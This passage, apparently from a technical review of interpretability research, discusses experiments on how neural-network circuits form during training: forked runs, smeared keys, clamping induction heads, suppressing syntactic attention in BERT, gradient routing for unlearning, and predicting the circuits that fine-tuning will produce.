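Algorithms replicate in some settings but not in others. Networks trained on modular addition with different seeds used the same trigonometric method with different frequencies, while the models of Li and colleagues learned different rules from data that favoured neither. Whether an algorithm replicates can also depend on how much detail researchers include when they describe it. Muşat's three networks all follow the chain but pass the information along by different routes, so they share an algorithm only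 if the description leaves out the routes.

A reliable report on a circuit should therefore include:

- the level of the claim, and how the researchers matched components between runs
- the number of runs, what the seed changed in each, and how many of them had the mechanism, including failed and unusual runs
- the overlap between repeated searches of the same model
- for any before-and-after comparison, the differences between reruns of the same training
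- a causal test in every run, since similar attention patterns may have different effects

Small numbers of runs support only modest claims. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding a mechanism in five out of five runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, and finding it in 30 out of 30 with a rate as low as about 90%. Pretraining a large model even five times is too expensive for most researchers, but repeating the circuit search takes little compute, and a short LoRA run like those of Chen and colleagues takes little enough to repeat 20 times.

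## Experiments that intervene while a circuit is forming

Repeated training runs show how often a circuit forms, but not what would happen if it did not. Ablating the circuit in a finished network does not show this either. If a model stops continuing repeated sequences once a researcher removes its induction heads, the trained model depends on those heads. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not prove the ability developed because the heads formed. The model may have learned the ability with another mechanism, which weakened after the induction heads began doing the same task.

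Ablation can also overstate how much a model currently relies on a component. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes how this might happen with a vestigial component, one that no longer does anything useful. If later components have learned to cancel its output, removing it leaves the cancelling signal unopposed, and performance falls. Researchers have to change the training to find out what a circuit's formation contributed.

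### Forking a training run

In a forked run, a researcher copies one checkpoint, continues training the copies with one factor varied between them, and compares the results. The copies have the same history up to the fork, so later differences come from the changed factor or from chance. The researcher can estimate the size of the chance differences by training several copies under each condition with different data orders.

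For example, a researcher could make several copies of a language model just before its induction heads normally form, and stop half the copies from developing previous-token heads. If only those copies fail to improve at in-context learning, the improvement probably depends on the circuit forming. But the intervention might have harmed something else, so a useful control would be a third group in which the researcher blocks attention to a different position, such as the token three places back.

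Forks can also show when the outcome of training becomes settled. Frankle and colleagues (2020) restarted training from different checkpoints, with different random noise each time, and compared the final weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of two continuations. They looked for a barrier in the loss $L$ on the straight line between them, which can be written as

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0\le t\le 1} L\big((1-t)\theta_1 + t\theta_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big)$$

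A barrier is the rise in loss along a path between two networks' weights. If the loss is 0.2 at both ends and rises to 0.9 in between, the barrier is 0.7. Runs continued from the same early checkpoint could end up separated by a barrier, while runs continued from a later one tended to have almost none between them. Lubana and colleagues (2023) conjectured that two networks use different mechanisms if a barrier remains after matching their interchangeable units. Two networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

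Many experiments instead change a factor from the first training step, which amounts to forking the run at its random starting weights. These experiments can show that the factor matters, but not when during training it matters.

### Smeared keys

The first well-known intervention on a circuit's formation came from Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study of induction heads. They had seen these heads and in-context learning appear together, but only in models with at least two layers, so they changed the architecture to let the heads form in a one-layer model.

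An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and attends where the two match. In the text about Ada Lovelace, the key at "Lovelace" normally says nothing about the preceding "Ada" unless a previous-token head has added that information. The modified models mix the two keys directly:

$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

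Here $k_j^h$ is the ordinary key of head $h$ at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is that head's learned weight, between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.6, the key at "Lovelace" is 60% the ordinary key of "Lovelace" and 40% that of "Ada", so the query at a later "Ada" can match it without help from an earlier layer.

With these smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues had also raised the possibility that the models might be learning at that point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. The one-layer result is some evidence against this explanation, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

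However, smeared keys could help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of induction. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

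### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Smeared keys supply one part of the circuit ready-made. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to every part in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on sequences containing two labelled handwritten characters and a third for the network to label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to use the context. Its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, while it chose between the two labels it had seen, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

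The finished network shows how little ablation can reveal about learning. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered performance by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. The team then trained a separate network from scratch for each second-layer head, with only that head active in the layer. Every version learned the task, but later than the full network. The additional heads therefore made learning faster but were not needed for the final performance.

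To study the sudden rise, the team used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. The network does not have to learn a clamped step, so the loss curve shows how it learns the remaining ones. In a simplified case, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to reach a product of 1. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three start at 0.01, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.0001. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, $a$ starts growing at a rate of 0.99 and approaches its target smoothly. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore suggests that at least two parts still depend on each other.

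Singh and colleagues applied this test to a network with one second-layer head:

| What the researchers supplied | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The attention pattern of a previous-token head | Much the same |
| The whole output of the first layer | Shorter transition, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 steps |
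| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth |

The researchers concluded that the transition results from three interacting sub-circuits. One records the previous token, another matches the current character to the earlier one, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as easy and focused on how the network finds the right position.

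The division also explained why the transition came later when the data had more kinds of character or more labels. With the other parts clamped, more kinds of character slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. Since each sub-circuit learned much faster alone than the whole circuit did, short clamped runs might replace full runs for predicting how a change in the data will affect timing. The team suggested that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but did not test this.

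This is strong causal evidence, but only about one small network. Clamping gives the other parts perfect inputs from the start, which never happens in ordinary training, and a larger model might divide the computation differently. Theory is another way to predict timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges in a minimal task grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would therefore make the head take about four times as long to form.

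### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened in the training of BERT, a realistic language model. BERT develops attention heads that follow grammatical relations, called syntactic attention structure, during a sharp drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, just before its grammar improves.

To test whether the structure causes the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

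$$L = L_{\text{fill-in}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$D(i)$ contains the words that grammatically depend on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss | Language-understanding tasks | Grammar test |
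|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With constant suppression, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. But the suppressed models still scored 0.67 at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would score 0.50, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar is too strong. They themselves note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty also applies to all attention between related words, whatever purpose that attention serves. Related words are often close together, so part of the harm may come from losing local information.

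The timing of the suppression mattered more than the suppression itself. When the suppression ended after 3,000 steps, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than usual. The loss was also slightly lower than usual, though this difference was no longer significant after longer training. When the suppression continued much longer, the structure never made its usual jump, even after the penalty ended.

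Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between two strategies. The suppressed models improved suddenly at about 6,000 steps, apparently by learning a strategy that depends less on which words are close together. A short suppression may let the model learn some useful patterns of this kind before the syntactic heads form. Once the other strategy is established, it seems to keep those heads from forming. The models whose penalty ended during the transition at 6,000 steps were the worst by every measure.

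The opposite happened with class-selective neurons in image networks, where a heavy penalty did harm in the first epoch but almost none later. Whether early suppression does harm therefore depends on the mechanism, so researchers have to test each one.

### Concentrated and distributed circuits

The learning rule can affect how a circuit forms without changing its algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. The networks used the same kind of periodic computation as those of Nanda and colleagues, but spread it over very different numbers of neurons.

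To count the neurons in use, the team measured the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

If two of four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the other two have weights of 0, the effective number of neurons is 2. With Adam, a common optimiser, the first hidden layer used about 154 of its 256 neurons by this measure. The team then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, and the number rose to 254. Accuracy on unseen sums fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

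Weight decay constantly shrinks a neuron's weights, and a neuron with a weak learning signal cannot make up for the loss, so it falls out of use. Adjusting the decay for each neuron, without changing the learning signals, spread the circuit just as widely.

The team also forked a grokked network at epoch 20,000. The copy that continued with the ordinary rule kept its concentrated circuit. In the copy that switched to equal signals, the circuit spread over more than 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, while accuracy stayed above 98%. The two kinds of circuit had different strengths:

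| Test | Concentrated | Distributed | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% | – |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The distributed circuit tolerated damage better but was no faster at learning subtraction than a new network. The concentrated circuit learned it more than twice as fast, largely because it had nearly unused neurons available. Removing those neurons first increased the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs, about two thirds of the difference in learning time between the two circuits. Both kinds of pretrained network learned multiplication, which doesn't use the same frequencies, more slowly than a new network did.

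Sager and colleagues therefore caution that the size of a circuit reflects how the network was trained as well as what the task requires. The evidence for this is good in modular addition, where the results were consistent across seeds and several controls. This effect may matter less for language models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. In a 30-million-parameter language model, 24% of MLP neurons were nearly unused when weight decay was added to the gradient in ordinary Adam, as in the addition networks, compared with 0.9% with AdamW.

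### Choosing where a mechanism forms

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the researcher decide which part of a network learns from which data. During training, they replace a component's activity $a$ with

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. Since $x$ always equals $a$, the network's output does not change. If the mask $m$ is 1, the example can update the weights behind this component as usual. If it is 0, no learning signal passes through.

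Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that the word "California" could update only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words, whose updates they had not restricted. They call this absorption. Increasing the value in that dimension made the model write about California.

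Absorption could make it easier to remove an ability. The team trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from stories about forests to them, and deleted the neurons after training. A short round of fine-tuning on other stories then repaired the side effects. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, presumably because the extra neurons had also absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones.

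Researchers who want to erase a circuit from an ordinary model have to find all of it first. With gradient routing, they know in advance where most of it should be, but they have to decide before pretraining which ability they may want to remove. Absorption could also draw in related knowledge they would like to keep. The largest model in these unlearning experiments had 0.7 billion parameters.

### Predicting the circuit that fine-tuning will produce

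Some developers try to limit side effects by fine-tuning only the components that matter for a task. They usually look for these components in the model before fine-tuning. But if the task is new to the model, the relevant circuit does not exist yet. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to predict that circuit with a small trial run.

They fine-tune the model for one epoch on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. The resulting change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, shows the direction in which training is heading. They then estimate how important each component would be if training continued $K$ times as far in that direction:

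$$E_{\text{future}} \approx E_{\text{now}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E$ is a component's estimated causal effect on the output, and $S$ is how strongly that effect responds to changes in the weights. Suppose a component's effect is now 0.2. If its response at the start implies an increase of 0.3 over the whole distance, and its response at the end implies an increase of 0.1, the predicted effect is 0.2 plus the average of the two increases, or 0.4. The team averages the results for ten values of $K$, then concentrates the fine-tuning on the components with the highest scores.

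The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B after training on arithmetic and logic problems. In the last four rows, the team updated only 20% of the individual weights:

| How the team chose the weights | Arithmetic | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16% | 69% |
| At random | 44% | 88% |
| From the original model | 56% | 87% |
| From the model after the trial run | 87% | 93% |
| From the predicted future model | 99% | 99% |

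On arithmetic, most of the gain over the original model's circuit came from the trial run, before any extrapolation. The extrapolation helped more on harder problems, with up to seven digits or six steps. Full fine-tuning did worse than training a random fifth of the weights, which suggests that the settings did not suit it, so the comparison with full fine-tuning is not very informative. The paper's language-understanding scores for its own method differ by exactly ten points between two tables, which is probably a misprint.

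The prediction ranks components but doesn't describe how they will work together. The team checked it against a fully fine-tuned model on the name task, and the trial run on 1% of the data gave a better match than one on 10%. All the tasks had very short answers, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a chatbot's longer replies.

### Early warning, checkpoint choice and protection

If a mechanism forms before the ability it supports, a developer could watch for the mechanism and prepare for the ability. Syntactic attention precedes grammatical ability, and Barez and colleagues report a similar order for factual recall. But researchers found nearly all such signals by looking back from a known result, and the signals can also be misleading. In one of Chou and Hoang's configurations, most networks formed a robust head but none generalised, so every alarm based on that head would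 have been false.

Warnings are closer to practical use for some behaviours, even without a known circuit. According to Biderman and colleagues, intermediate checkpoints predict what a model will have memorised by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models do. A developer could then remove sensitive text before the model memorises it. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activity for traits such as sycophancy, and movement along them during fine-tuning tracks changes in the model's personality. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that used these vectors to flag training data likely to cause such changes, and to limit them by steering the model during training.

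Saved checkpoints also let developers recover an ability that later training has weakened. In the small networks that Singh and colleagues trained, in-context learning peaked and then faded while the loss kept improving. An earlier checkpoint lacks whatever the model learned afterwards, however, and developers will notice the peak only if they test for the ability during training. The BERT results suggest that developers should avoid changing the training settings during a transition, though this evidence comes from one kind of penalty in one type of model.

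The evidence that developers can protect a circuit during fine-tuning is weaker. Chen, Zhu and Wang's method preserved general abilities somewhat better than the other methods they tested, but it selects the weights the new task needs, not those the old abilities depend on. They acknowledge that it does not resolve conflicts when the new task and the old abilities use the same neurons. Freezing an old circuit would not be enough. In the GPT-2 small model trained on random names, the altered S-inhibition heads would have misdirected even frozen name movers. A developer would also have to protect the circuit's inputs and retest the old ability.

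### Costs and access

A forked run can take fairly little compute if the effect of the intervention appears quickly. In large models, induction heads form perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training, so a researcher studying their formation can fork the run near its beginning and stop soon afterwards. Ten continuations that each last 2% of the run would use about a fifth of the compute of the original training. If the researcher has to run all ten to the end, they would use nearly as much compute as ten full runs.

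Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 154 of them take about 2.2 terabytes. An exact fork also requires the optimiser's running averages and the order of the remaining data. In Chen, Zhu and Wang's tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, the time needed to find the important components rose faster than model size.

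Access is the bigger obstacle for outside researchers. Most developers of deployed models do not publish intermediate checkpoints, so independent groups mainly work with open families such as Pythia and OLMo. Developers can save checkpoints and run these experiments on their own models, but others cannot check the results without access to the same material.

The largest experiments on what a model learns have changed the training data instead of a circuit. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered in different ways to remove material related to biological weapons. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and adversarial fine-tuning could not easily add it. This shows that preventing a model from learning something can work at that scale, but the experiment did not control which mechanisms formed.

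Barez and colleagues outline how a developer could combine monitoring with intervention. The developer would choose a quantity to track and set an acceptable range in advance. If the quantity left that range, the developer would change the data, change the training settings or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test whether the problem came back as training continued. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.
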